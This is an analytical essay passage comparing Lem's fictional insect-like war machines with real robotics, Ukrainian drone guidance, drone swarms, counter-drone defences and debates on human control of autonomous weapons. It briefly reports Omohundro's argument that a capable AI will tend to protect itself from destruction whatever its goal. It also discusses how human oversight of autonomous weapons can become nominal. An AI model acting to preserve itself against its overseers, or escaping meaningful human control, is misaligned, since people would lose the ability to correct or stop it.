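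Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed less than a kilogram, walked without any part of its program working out where to put its feet. A raised leg swung forward and then came down. Whenever one leg swung forward, the other five, which were on the ground, moved back a little and pushed the body ahead. A small central mechanism raised the legs in turn, which made the robot walk. Additional layers let Genghis climb over a pile of books. Another made it stand still until its heat sensors picked up a person, and then, as Brooks and Flynn put it, "he attacks". The control system consisted of 57 finite state machines, simple programs that switch between a few states when they receive a signal. Two people did most of the work, and the robot was ready in twelve weeks.

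This is about as close to Lem's artificial instinct as anyone came in that decade. Brooks and Flynn also shared Lem's economic reasoning. They wanted to replace one expensive planetary rover with many cheap ones, so that a single failure would not matter, and they looked forward to disposable "gnat robots" printed on silicon by the thousand. Their article is about exploring planets, but the US Office of Naval Research and the Pentagon's research agency provided part of the money. Nobody has yet sent millions of tiny robots into the solar system. Control was probably not the main difficulty, since Squirt, a robot slightly larger than a cubic inch, needed only 1,300 bytes of code, while motors and batteries already made up most of a small robot's bulk.

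Another of their robots, Herbert, wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans from desks. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between its fingers, so it would also take a can that a person handed to it. Brooks and Flynn count this as a strength because the robot could take advantage of lucky chances. On a battlefield it would be a weakness, because an enemy could trigger the response deliberately.

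Brooks later co-founded iRobot. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner, launched in 2002, used simple reactions of this kind to find its own way round a room, where a wrong turn did little harm. A human operator controlled the company's military robot, the PackBot, which American soldiers used in Afghanistan and Iraq to search caves and examine bombs.

Brooks also used the history of evolution, but he drew the opposite conclusion from Lem's. Insects appeared between 400 and 500 million years ago, so Lem's "almost a billion" is roughly double the real figure. They appeared about three billion years after the first cells, and human beings followed less than half a billion years later. If time measures difficulty, insects were the harder step. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) Brooks argued that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive and act. Hans Moravec,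 a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made a similar point in *Mind Children* (1988), observing that computers could play draughts like an adult but could not see and move like a one-year-old. Neither argument is conclusive, because evolution did not have human beings as a goal and engineers work with different tools. But the order of events shows only that instinct can exist without intelligence, not that it is easier to build.

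### Whether intelligence hinders a soldier

To show that intelligence can harm a soldier, Lem compares him with a bee, which will sting to defend its hive although the sting kills it. Lem writes that a soldier's "instinct for self-preservation" can interfere with his fighting, but that is an instinct, not intelligence. A designer can leave the wish to survive out of a clever machine as well as a stupid one, so the example does not support making weapons stupid.

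The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a better argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He argued that a sufficiently capable machine will tend to protect itself whatever its goal is, because it cannot reach the goal if it is destroyed. That might make an intelligent machine reluctant to fight. The argument applies less to a drone whose goal is to blow itself up against a tank.

Among human soldiers, intelligence seems to help. Scribner, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Are Smart Tankers Better?*, found that American tank crews scored better in gunnery when their gunners and commanders had done better on the military's aptitude test. Soldiers also do more than hit targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) opens with the words of a Russian prisoner who had seen only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered, when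 he saw his first Ukrainian soldiers. The Ukrainians could fight him from a distance, but soldiers still came in person to take him prisoner.

### The last 500 metres

The software that steers small attack drones in their last seconds of flight is a good test of Lem's idea. Much of the fighting in Ukraine relies on FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Both armies jam the radio link, so the pilot may lose control before the drone arrives. Engineers therefore attach a module to the drone. According to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, it may consist of only a chip and a camera. It helps the pilot recognise objects and lock on to one, and it can fly the last stretch without him.

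In the common version, the pilot picks a target on the screen while he still has a video feed. The software then tracks that object in the image and steers towards it, even if the connection fails. The Kyiv Independent compared this to the focus tracking that any decent camera has had for years.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk's firm, The Fourth Law, makes a drone of this kind. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), he says the drone's onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. He calls the software "very different" from the AI that powers Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, or even the AI that steers a Tesla. Homing in on one object is much simpler than driving a truck through traffic, where a child may run into the road. Azhnyuk's comparison separates these two jobs, which Lem had put on the same level.

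Even this limited ability has a large effect. The 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, found that autonomous navigation over the last 100 to 1,000 metres raised a drone's chance of success from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, as Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports. At the old rate an attacker needs five to ten drones on average to hit a target, and at the new one between one and two. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) quotes Bondar as saying that one or two drones now often do what took eight or nine. Both claims come from the same study, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Still, Lem was right at least that a machine often needs only to keep one object in view and fly into it to kill people and destroy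 vehicles at the front.

The failures are also what one would expect from a narrow skill. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In 2024 and early 2025 both armies had so much trouble with machine learning in drones that they turned to fibre-optic models, which a pilot controls through a thin cable that cannot be jammed. An analyst in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) explains that the software compares what the camera sees with stored examples and adjusts the flight, but does not "understand" the situation. Another expert in the article warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

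Both sides are nevertheless reducing the pilot's role. In her 2025 study, Bondar still described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration, and a Ukrainian programmer in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* called what existed "task-level autonomy". Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that guided themselves. She adds that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, which makes them fully autonomous weapons, but she does not say that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. Analysts suspect that Russia has been using recent daytime attacks partly to train and calibrate such systems.

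### Insect brains and talking machines

Ukrainian developers made the guidance software by retraining publicly available AI models on images from combat, not by copying insects. The usual image-recognition networks descend from a program that the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980 and modelled on the visual system of mammals, mainly on experiments with cats. Lem's experts would have been surprised that engineers got their artificial instinct from artificial intelligence research.

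Insect-brain research has moved more slowly, but it has produced results. In October 2024 an international group called FlyWire published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simple computer simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons that take part in feeding and grooming. In the same year Tom van Dijk and colleagues at Delft built a 56-gram drone that retraces its route much as an ant does, by comparing the view with a few stored snapshots. It followed routes of up to 100 metres and needed less than 20 bytes of memory per metre. The wasp's behaviour remains largely unexplained. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) studied gene activity in the brain to look for the mechanisms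 behind a digger wasp's care for her young. Lem dated the "splendid results" of insect research to the middle of the twenty-first century, which is still to come.

Lem's prediction about general intelligence seems likely to be disproved much sooner. In his account, generations of computer scientists try "in vain" to imitate the human mind, and he mocks the enthusiasts who taught computers to hold "stupid conversations with not-too-bright people". Conversation turned out to be a very productive starting point. Large language models such as Claude learn from enormous amounts of text and can discuss almost any subject, write computer programs and solve unfamiliar problems. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

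Lem was right about one thing. At the start of the essay he writes that artificial intelligence became a force "precisely because it did not become the machine embodiment of the human mind", and language models are indeed not copies of a human brain. But he expected machines to become powerful by doing without intelligence, whereas these models became useful by doing work that people need intelligence to do.

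The two kinds of machine still mostly do different jobs in war. The most capable language models run in data centres, so a drone that loses its radio link cannot use them. A small program that tracks a shape in a video image fits on a cheap chip and keeps working. Lem's preference for simple machines at the front still makes sense for now because of jamming, weight and price. These reasons are weaker than his, and better chips could remove them.

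## Armies of machine insects and actual drone swarms

In "The Upside-Down Evolution", Lem gives two reasons for shrinking a soldier with the abilities of a wasp, which could otherwise be as big as a tank. One is the cost of heavy weapons, and the other is the atom bomb, which in his account forces armies to become small, much as an ancient catastrophe favoured small animals.

### The asteroid and the insects

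Lem's example is the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, which he dates to 65 million years ago in the essay and 70 million in *Peace on Earth* (geologists now say 66). A body ten kilometres wide threw up enough dust to stop photosynthesis for at least four months. The large plant-eaters starved, and then the predators that ate them. Lem writes that the number of insect species fell only from about 750,000 to 700,000, and that ants, termites and bees survived almost unharmed. He concludes that the more destructive a force or weapon is, the smaller a system must be to survive it. An army cannot shrink its soldiers to the size of ants, so it has to replace them. Humanoid robots would not work, because guided missiles would hit anything so large.

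The fossils support him only in part. Nobody knows how many insect species lived at the time, so his totals are guesses, but palaeontologists agree that few whole families of insects died out. Conrad Labandeira and colleagues studied insect damage on fossil leaves from North Dakota and reported in 2002 that insects with specialised diets had almost disappeared. In 2013 Sandra Rehan and colleagues reconstructed the family tree of carpenter bees and found that it stopped branching for millions of years from about the time of the impact, which suggests that many bees died. Size was a poor guide to survival in other groups too. Crocodiles survived, while about nine in ten species of planktonic foraminifera, tiny shelled creatures of the open sea, died out.

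Lem's own account of the extinction also weakens his rule. The dinosaurs starved, and small animals did better partly because they needed less food. Machines don't eat, so being small wouldn't help them in this way. An army under atomic attack mostly dies of blast, heat and radiation, and heat damages small things more because they have more surface for their weight. A flash that only scorches a log will burn up a leaf. Insects tolerate far more radiation than people, largely because the cells of adult insects seldom divide, but this advantage doesn't apply to machines. Lem gives his machines nerve centres made of arsenic compounds. He probably means gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that engineers of the time valued for its resistance to radiation.

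The comparison of sizes is off as well. Lem puts the energy of the impact on a level with all the world's nuclear weapons, or perhaps higher. At a typical speed of 20 kilometres a second, the mass he gives for the asteroid implies

½ × 3.6 × 10¹⁵ kg × (2 × 10⁴ m/s)² ≈ 7 × 10²³ joules,

or about 170 million megatons of TNT, which is roughly ten thousand times the arsenals of 1983.

A better argument for small weapons is that they are easier to spread out. If a bomb destroys everything within a radius *r*, and an army is spread evenly over an area *A*, the bomb destroys a fraction πr²/*A* of the army, whether it consists of tanks or beetles. Small, cheap units help because a state can afford enough of them to cover a large area. Lem also makes this argument, which doesn't depend on the dinosaurs, when he writes that the bomb made it necessary to disperse armies and even individual soldiers.

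### Synsects and microarmies

The resulting soldiers are synsects, or synthetic insects. Lem describes ceramic crustaceans, titanium worms that dig themselves in before an atomic strike and crawl out afterwards, and flying models that are plane, pilot and missile in one. Some synsects pierce the body like bullets, while others creep into gun barrels and fuel tanks and corrode the metal or set off the ammunition. Lem warns readers not to picture metal copies of real insects. He compares himself to someone explaining a modern city to Columbus's contemporaries and having to describe cars as carriages without horses.

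A single synsect is worth as little as a single bee. What fights is the microarmy, and it has to manage without headquarters, because atomic strikes destroy communications as well as troops. Lem's designers solve this in two ways, which he calls autonomy and telotropism. (The English novel has "independence" and "teletopism".)

An autonomous microarmy behaves like a swarm of locusts. Each machine carries its own instructions, so nobody has to send it orders. The swarm closes up again after an atomic strike.

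Biologists and programmers later showed how a swarm can stay together without a leader. In 1987 the American programmer Craig Reynolds simulated flocks of birds with three rules: keep your distance from your neighbours, fly in the same direction as they do, and stay near them. In 2006 Jerome Buhl and colleagues put young locusts into a ring-shaped arena. When there were few locusts, they wandered separately, but above a certain density they abruptly began to march together. Later experiments suggested that locusts march partly to get away from the ones behind, which bite them.

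Lem was right that a swarm can be orderly without anyone giving orders, but an army needs more than that. Flying locusts mostly go where the wind takes them, while a microarmy has to reach a particular factory and stop when the war is over. Lem explains how it would do this only by calling it "preprogrammed".

A telotropic microarmy approaches its target in pieces from many directions and fuses into a weapon there, so the enemy never sees anything worth shooting at. Lem's simplest example is an atomic bomb that travels as a cloud of particles too thin to tell from fog.

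### Telling friend from foe

Lem considers telling friend from enemy the hardest problem of unhuman war. Twentieth-century air forces used passwords. A radar station sent a radio challenge and treated any aircraft that failed to answer correctly as an enemy. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew members. Investigators thought the plane's identification equipment had probably failed. Lem declares passwords useless for microarmies, whose machines can pass for pollen or drops of water, and has their designers borrow from the immune system instead.

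The immune system makes cells with random receptors and destroys most of those that react to the body's own tissue, so whatever the surviving cells attack is probably foreign. In 1994 the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and colleagues used the same principle to detect computer viruses. Their program generates random patterns, discards all that match the protected files, and keeps the rest as detectors. If each detector has a probability *p* of detecting a given change, then *n* independent detectors all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 500 detectors and *p* at 1 per cent, this probability is about 0.7 per cent.

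The method needs a complete description of "self" and treats everything else as foreign. That works on a hard disk, but on a battlefield most of what is foreign isn't the enemy. It includes farmers, medics and soldiers of neutral countries. Lem avoids this problem because his "biotropic" microarms kill everything that lives. A microarmy that had to spare civilians would also need a description of the enemy, and the enemy would try hard not to match it.

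### Energy, wind and radio

The American roboticist Robin Murphy admired *Peace on Earth* in a 2022 Robohub article, *Peace on Earth (1987)*, but noted that Lem "hand waves over limiting factors such as power and communication". Both are serious problems for insect-sized machines.

Theory at first seems to favour small flyers. The least power that a machine of mass *m* needs to hover on rotors or wings that sweep an area *A* is

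P = (mg)^(3/2) / √(2ρA),

where *g* is gravity and ρ the density of air. If a designer shrinks every length by the same factor, the power needed per gram falls with the square root of the length, so a machine a hundredth as long needs only a tenth as much. In practice other losses eat up the gain. Drag wastes more of a tiny wing's effort, tiny motors turn less of their electricity into motion, and the casing takes up more of a tiny battery. A migrating locust also burns fat, which holds about forty times as much energy per gram as a good lithium battery, and it can refuel in any field.

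RoboBee, a flapping robot built in a Harvard laboratory, flew under control in 2013 but got its power through a wire. In 2019 a version with solar cells flew without the wire for less than a second, under lamps about three times as bright as sunlight. In 2025 Kevin Chen's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept a wire-powered robot lighter than a paperclip in the air for almost 17 minutes. The same year, a team at Berkeley flew a 21-milligram machine that drew its power from a magnetic field around it.

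Armies have long been interested in machine insects. Law in Action's *Killer Robotic Insects* mentions MAST, a US Army programme for small autonomous robots. In June 2025 Chinese state television showed a mosquito-sized drone from the military's National University of Defense Technology, but gave no evidence of how far it could fly. The smallest drones that soldiers use widely are much larger. The Black Hornet, a pocket helicopter for looking over walls, weighed 33 grams in its third version and weighs 70 in its fourth. A German company, Swarm Biotactics, avoids the need for batteries to power movement by steering live cockroaches that carry small electronic backpacks. It raised €10 million in 2025. Lem instead expected engineers to copy the insect's nervous system.

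Wind is also a problem for insect-sized machines. A locust flies at four or five metres a second, so a moderate breeze can carry it backwards. Lem writes that a microarmy gets through enemy defences as easily as rain or snow, but the comparison also fits in a way he didn't intend, since wind can blow all three off course.

Radio is difficult for machines this small because a simple antenna works best at about a quarter of the wavelength, which for ordinary Wi-Fi is three centimetres, longer than a hornet. Higher frequencies allow shorter antennas but generally carry less far. Short range is enough for a locust-like swarm, since each machine needs only to detect its neighbours. Telotropism requires much more, because every piece must track its own position and which pieces have already arrived. In 2014 Michael Rubenstein and colleagues at Harvard had 1,024 small robots assemble themselves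 into a star on a flat table, which took about twelve hours.

The self-assembling atomic cloud would not produce a nuclear explosion, which requires the material to come together compactly and almost instantaneously. In a cloud that drifts in and settles, the reaction would begin while the material was still loose and arriving, and its heat would push everything apart again. The target would be left with radioactive contamination. In the novel the enemy defends itself by forcing the cloud to condense too early, but the reaction would start too early even without that defense.

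### Fire ants

Ten years after Lem's essay, the American defence analyst Libicki (1994) predicted a similar battlefield for a different reason. In *The Small and the Many*, he argued that cheap electronics would make everything large visible, and that guided weapons would then destroy whatever was visible. Hiding requires suppressing every trace, and each further reduction costs more, while searching only requires amplifying the traces that remain, which gets cheaper with every generation of chips. He therefore doubted the future of any vehicle big enough to carry a person. Lem makes the same point in passing when he rejects humanoid robots, but his main argument rests on nuclear weapons. Libicki's reason has held up better. Conventional missiles and drones have destroyed thousands of tanks in Ukraine, and Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that machines increasingly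 hold the country's front line.

Libicki expected warfare to change in stages. At first, forces would hide and appear only to shoot. Next, the United States would cover the battlefield with a network of sensors, which he called the Mesh. Finally, the large radar planes in the network would become targets, and millions of tiny devices would replace them. He called this "fire-ant warfare". Sensors would be the size of bottle caps and projectiles the size of Coke bottles. Some sensors would crawl up to a tank and eat through its gaskets or foul its air supply. Thousands of floating, handkerchief-like sheets, powered by solar paint, would drift into aircraft engines. He borrowed the image of robots as ants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Brooks and Flynn had built theirs.

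Unlike Lem, Libicki considered how the devices would communicate. An uncompressed high-definition video picture would need 800 megahertz of radio spectrum, far too much for millions of devices, so each could report only anomalies. The links between the parts were the system's main weakness, but a jammer would have to drown out signals from every direction, and using that much power would make it easy to find. For recognition, Libicki kept the password, which Lem had declared useless, as a digital signature that neighbouring devices would know.

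He also thought that a large enough number of cheap devices would exhaust any defence. An old piece of mathematics shows when this works. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described two forces, *x* and *y*, that shoot at each other. If each *x* destroys *a* enemies per minute and each *y* destroys *b*, then *x* wins when

a·x² > b·y².

If *k* smaller machines replace every *x*, each with 1/*k* of the firepower and *k* times as easy to destroy, both sides of the inequality grow by the factor *k*, so the outcome doesn't change. Using many small machines helps only if each loses less in strength than it saves in price. That is true against tanks, since a cheap drone with a small charge can wreck one, but it may not be true against a bunker.

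In *Swarming and the future of conflict*, the RAND researchers Arquilla and Ronfeldt proposed a related way for human soldiers to fight. They defined swarming as repeated, coordinated attacks from all directions. Small units would gather to attack and then scatter, as in telotropism.

### Slaughterbots

In November 2017 the short film *Slaughterbots* brought the idea to a mass audience. It begins with the head of an arms company on stage, presenting a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and kills with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones against members of Congress and students. Crowder (2017) called the film "deeply creepy" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine whose doomsday clock opens Lem's military history. *Drone Swarms*, a study published by the American government, says the film had more than 70 million views by the end of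 2018.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made the film with professional film-makers after slides had failed to persuade diplomats in Geneva. Russell (2022) argues that without a person to carry or protect, a lethal drone could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish, and a shipping container could hold a million. Nobody has to supervise each one, so a few people could launch all of them at once, which makes them weapons of mass destruction. A nuclear attack crosses a visible threshold, but killing by drone could increase gradually from ten victims to a hundred thousand. The attackers could also choose their victims, for example all the men in a city or everyone of one religion.

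Russell fears that cheap autonomous weapons will give great power to small groups. Lem's essay hardly considers this danger. His microarmies fight other armies, and he assumes that only rich countries will have them. In the novel, states that cannot automate have to "sit quietly in the corner".

Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called the film science fiction in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology existed but, in a passage that Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes, he objected to four assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks. He added that chicken wire would stop the film's drones.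 Peter Lee, a specialist in military ethics, argued in *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?* that a selective killing machine would cost too much for terrorists and even for most armies, and that killers had simpler means. In Rwanda in 1994 they murdered 850,000 people, mostly with machetes and garden tools.

bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes a reply from Russell and colleagues that scalability follows from autonomy, and that factories were already producing small killing drones such as the American Switchblade. In *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, Weaver (2017), a computer-security researcher who also ran a drone company, agreed with the film that such weapons were feasible. He estimated that with $10 million he could set up production at about $200 per drone. The drones would not need a radio link that could be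 jammed.

Lee's point about expense has held up least well. DSHR's Blog's *Drones* (2024) estimated that the war in Ukraine had made precision strikes ten to a hundred times cheaper, putting them within reach of individuals. It added that the war had not yet produced slaughterbots, and there is still no confirmed case of a swarm hunting down civilians by their faces. Ukraine now uses a defense like Scharre's chicken wire, hanging nets over long stretches of road near the front, some of them old fishing nets from Brittany. The nets stop many drones, but a country that relies on them has a lot to cover.

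At the Geneva premiere, the Russian ambassador angrily told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, but a Turkish firm had already presented the Kargu, an explosive drone the size of a dinner plate. Russell cites a UN report that Kargus hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The UN panel's wording does not make clear whether the drones chose those targets themselves.

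### One swarm, or many drones at once

Most so-called swarms are just large numbers of drones. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words in the war in Ukraine, because people apply it to every big Russian Shahed attack. Wu's *Calm Before the Swarm* (2018) described an attack on two Russian bases in Syria that January as the first by a swarm. It involved thirteen homemade drones, and nothing suggests they reacted to each other. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones, smuggled into Russia in lorries, to strike several air bases. That is as close as anyone has come to Lem's army that gets past every defence, but President Zelensky said each drone had its own operator.

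The best-known early test of real coordination took place in October 2016 at China Lake in California. The Department of Defense (2017) announced that three fighter jets dropped 103 Perdix drones, which made decisions together, flew in formation and closed gaps when some dropped out. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, the group had no leader and shared a "distributed brain". An operator set the task, such as watching a field, and the drones worked out how to do it but could not change it. Each drone weighed 290 grams and stayed in the air for a little over 20 minutes.

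Perdix resembles Lem's self-healing cloud, but it would not grow to the same size because every drone communicated with every other one. A group of *n* drones has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 103 drones have 5,253 pairs, a thousand have about half a million, and a million have 500 billion. Locusts avoid this problem by watching only their neighbours. In 2017 the office was looking for companies to build a thousand Perdix, but no armed service is known to have adopted it.

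Since then, drone coordination has moved from test ranges into war, in small numbers. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer has flown on more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to Charter97's Russian summary of an article by Fink and Westlake (2026) in *NATO Drones*. The drones share information and divide up the tasks, while an operator confirms the target. In August 2026, the Ukrainian news site Glavcom relayed a report from *The Times* of groups of eight or more drones that find and hit targets by themselves. The two accounts differ on how much the operator still does. The mission count doesn't show how many missions involved more than a few drones, and *The Times* also described groups as small as two attack drones and a spotter.

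The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a simpler system for carrying supplies. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones fly without satellite navigation, and the operator takes over each one in the last minutes of its flight. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The system saves a lot of labour, but a central program coordinates the drones, which decide little among themselves.

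| Case | Drones | What holds the group together |
|---|---|---|
| Light shows, as Russell describes them | over 3,000 | a script from before take-off |
| Ukrainian raid on air bases, 2025 | 117 | human planning, with one operator per drone |
| Shahed attacks | often hundreds in a night | human planning and separate routes |
| Ukrainian supply flights | one group per operator | routes from a central program |
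| Swarmer groups | from three to eight or more | drones that share data and tasks |
| Perdix test | 103 | drones that decide together |

The distinction between the rows is becoming less clear. Ukrainian specialists have found that some newer Shaheds carry radio modems that let the drones relay signals for each other.

National programmes aim for much larger swarms. *The Times* reported that at least six companies elsewhere in Europe had tested swarm control with up to 18 drones per operator. American contractors had shown networks of more than 100, and the Pentagon wanted a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500. Under its Replicator initiative of 2023, the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered hundreds. In January 2026 it opened a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a swarm, which adds voice control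 to the playbook approach used with Perdix. Marcel Yon, who runs the German start-up Autonomous Teaming and sells such software, told *The Times* that swarms of thousands were only a matter of time and that 10,000 autonomous drones would amount to a new weapon of mass destruction, the same argument Russell makes.

### Defences against swarms

No defence works against Lem's microarmy, which quickly defeats the old weapons. Defenders in real wars can jam drones that need a pilot, use cheap interceptor drones against Shaheds, and protect roads and vehicles with nets. But Jens Römer of Zitis, a German agency that develops technology for the security services, told *The Times* that a swarm could soon overload the systems that detect and stop drones, and that methods that had worked in Ukraine were failing in the new conditions.

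High-power microwaves are the most direct defence against large swarms, because a beam disturbs the electronics of everything inside it, while a laser has to burn one drone at a time. In April 2025 the British army announced that a truck-mounted radio weapon had brought down two swarms in a single engagement, at about ten pence a shot. That August the American company Epirus showed a system that disabled 49 drones with one pulse. Both were demonstrations, and the British weapon reaches only about a kilometre. Lem's synsects might cope better than today's drones, because their shorter wires would pick up less energy from a beam, but shorter wires would also weaken their radios.

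Drones are harder to stop in cities. Weaver warned in 2017 that police cannot fire lasers or bullets into the air above a crowd, and that towns cannot afford million-dollar systems. In autumn 2025, reports of a few drones closed the airports of Copenhagen and Munich for hours.

### Lem's reputation as a prophet

Many of the readers who credit Lem with foreseeing drone warfare rely on the synsect pages. In June 2026 *Stanislaw Lem foresaw drones* (2026), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted them at length and added only that Lem is always worth reading. A website that reprints the essay introduces it as a prediction of twenty-first-century drone warfare. Earlier, a reader of Schneier on Security's *US Army Researching Bot Swarms* (2017) was reminded of a Lem essay in which roach-sized robots each carry a tiny piece of an atomic bomb. He had merged a passage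 in which the cockroach is the model for miniature policemen with another in which the bomb travels as dust.

Lem's description of a plane, pilot and missile in one fits the exploding drones used in Ukraine remarkably well. But he did not foresee drones as such, because Israel had used unmanned aircraft over Lebanon in 1982, a year before the German edition. His contribution was the idea of masses of disposable machines that fight as a group, which is often credited to others. *The rise of intelligent drone swarms* (2026), by French researchers on animal behaviour and aviation, begins with Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which a cloud of tiny robots hunts people. Murphy noticed that the idea was already in *Peace on Earth*. Lem had used it even earlier in *The Invincible*, whose machines are perhaps the survivors of a "robot war", as The MIT Press Reader's *Stanisław Lem's Prescient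 Vision of Artificial Life* puts it.

The literary scholar Peter Swirski rejects judging Lem by his predictions. In *The Cassandra Syndrome, or How Not to Be a Prophet* (2022), he argues that Lem cared less about predicting the future than about exploring the conceptual limits of science and technology. That fits the atomic cloud, which is poor physics but a clear picture of a weapon that forms only on arrival. For readers who do want to check the dates, as Lem suggested, the date he gave for the machine insects has not yet come.

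## Who commands when machines fight and advise

In "The Upside-Down Evolution", people no longer decide what a swarm attacks or when it stops. Officers have to retire because no human mind can take in what a microarmy is doing. Politicians keep their posts but end up repeating what the computers that prepare their information have led them to think. *Peace on Earth* includes the officers' retirement but leaves out the rule by computers, and its heads of state are merely helpless and confused.

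### The retirement of the generals

Lem's microarmy is more like a forest than a regiment, with many kinds of machine that compete with and depend on one another. He doubts that even a whole university senate would know enough to inspect it, let alone lead it in a campaign. Computers can plan for such an army better than field marshals can. A state that leaves a field marshal in charge will presumably lose to one that doesn't, so every state eventually retires its field marshals, though the highest ranks last a little longer than the sergeants. Some of the unemployed officers join a terrorist underground, which the miniature police then crush.

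The argument is weakest where it moves from surveying an army to commanding it. No general has ever known what each of 100,000 soldiers was doing. Commanders usually state a goal and some limits and leave the method to their subordinates, a practice that English-speaking armies call mission command. A general could treat a microarmy the same way and give it an area, a type of target and an hour at which to stop. But a good subordinate understands what the general meant and asks him when the orders no longer fit the situation, and machines run by artificial instinct do neither. So the general needs machines that reliably keep to their limits, and he can have them without understanding the whole army.

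Lem was more accurate about the officers who survey the battlefield. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which uses the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data on one map and suggests targets. She reported that about 20 people could match the work of a targeting cell that had needed around 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

At the top, however, the Pentagon plans to add a general. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon intends to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October. The armed services are also to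 create new career fields for robotics. The effort is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbows defeated French knights. The command is still a plan, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that some of the powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. A new general in 2027 wouldn't refute Lem, whose generals also survive for a time, but so far unmanned weapons have created careers for officers as well as ended them.

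### In, on and out of the loop

People who argue about autonomous weapons usually describe control by a person's relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch, or nobody is watching.

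The same machine can belong to any of the three. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril advertises it with an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, operators still make the final decision to attack, which puts them in the loop. The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar stations since the early 1990s, arguably needs no operator after launch. Recognizing a radar station by its signal is much easier than picking out soldiers among farmers, as some drones must do.

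A person on the loop also needs enough time to judge the targets. Suppose that one operator supervises 500 drones, the size of the Pentagon's planned "swarm of swarms", and spends ten seconds on one proposed target per drone. He needs 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes. A small drone like the Perdix, which can fly for about 20 minutes, would land long before he finished. He could instead approve the attack as a whole, or review only the doubtful cases, but the software would decide which cases those are.

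Critics of autonomous weapons therefore ask for more than a person with a stop button. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". Diplomats soon adopted it in treaty talks on these weapons but have never agreed on a definition. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, for example by stopping when a soldier surrenders. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understood both what the machine could do and their own responsibility for it.

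By this standard, a drone that flies its last 500 metres on its own could be under meaningful control, if its pilot chose the target and knew what the software would do. A man who presses "approve" every few seconds without understanding the list of targets would not be in control, even though he is in the loop. Lem's generals fail the second condition because nobody understands the microarmy. His argument is stronger when read this way, since even a general who could set the limits of an attack might be unable to explain why the machines broke them.

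### Directive 3000.09

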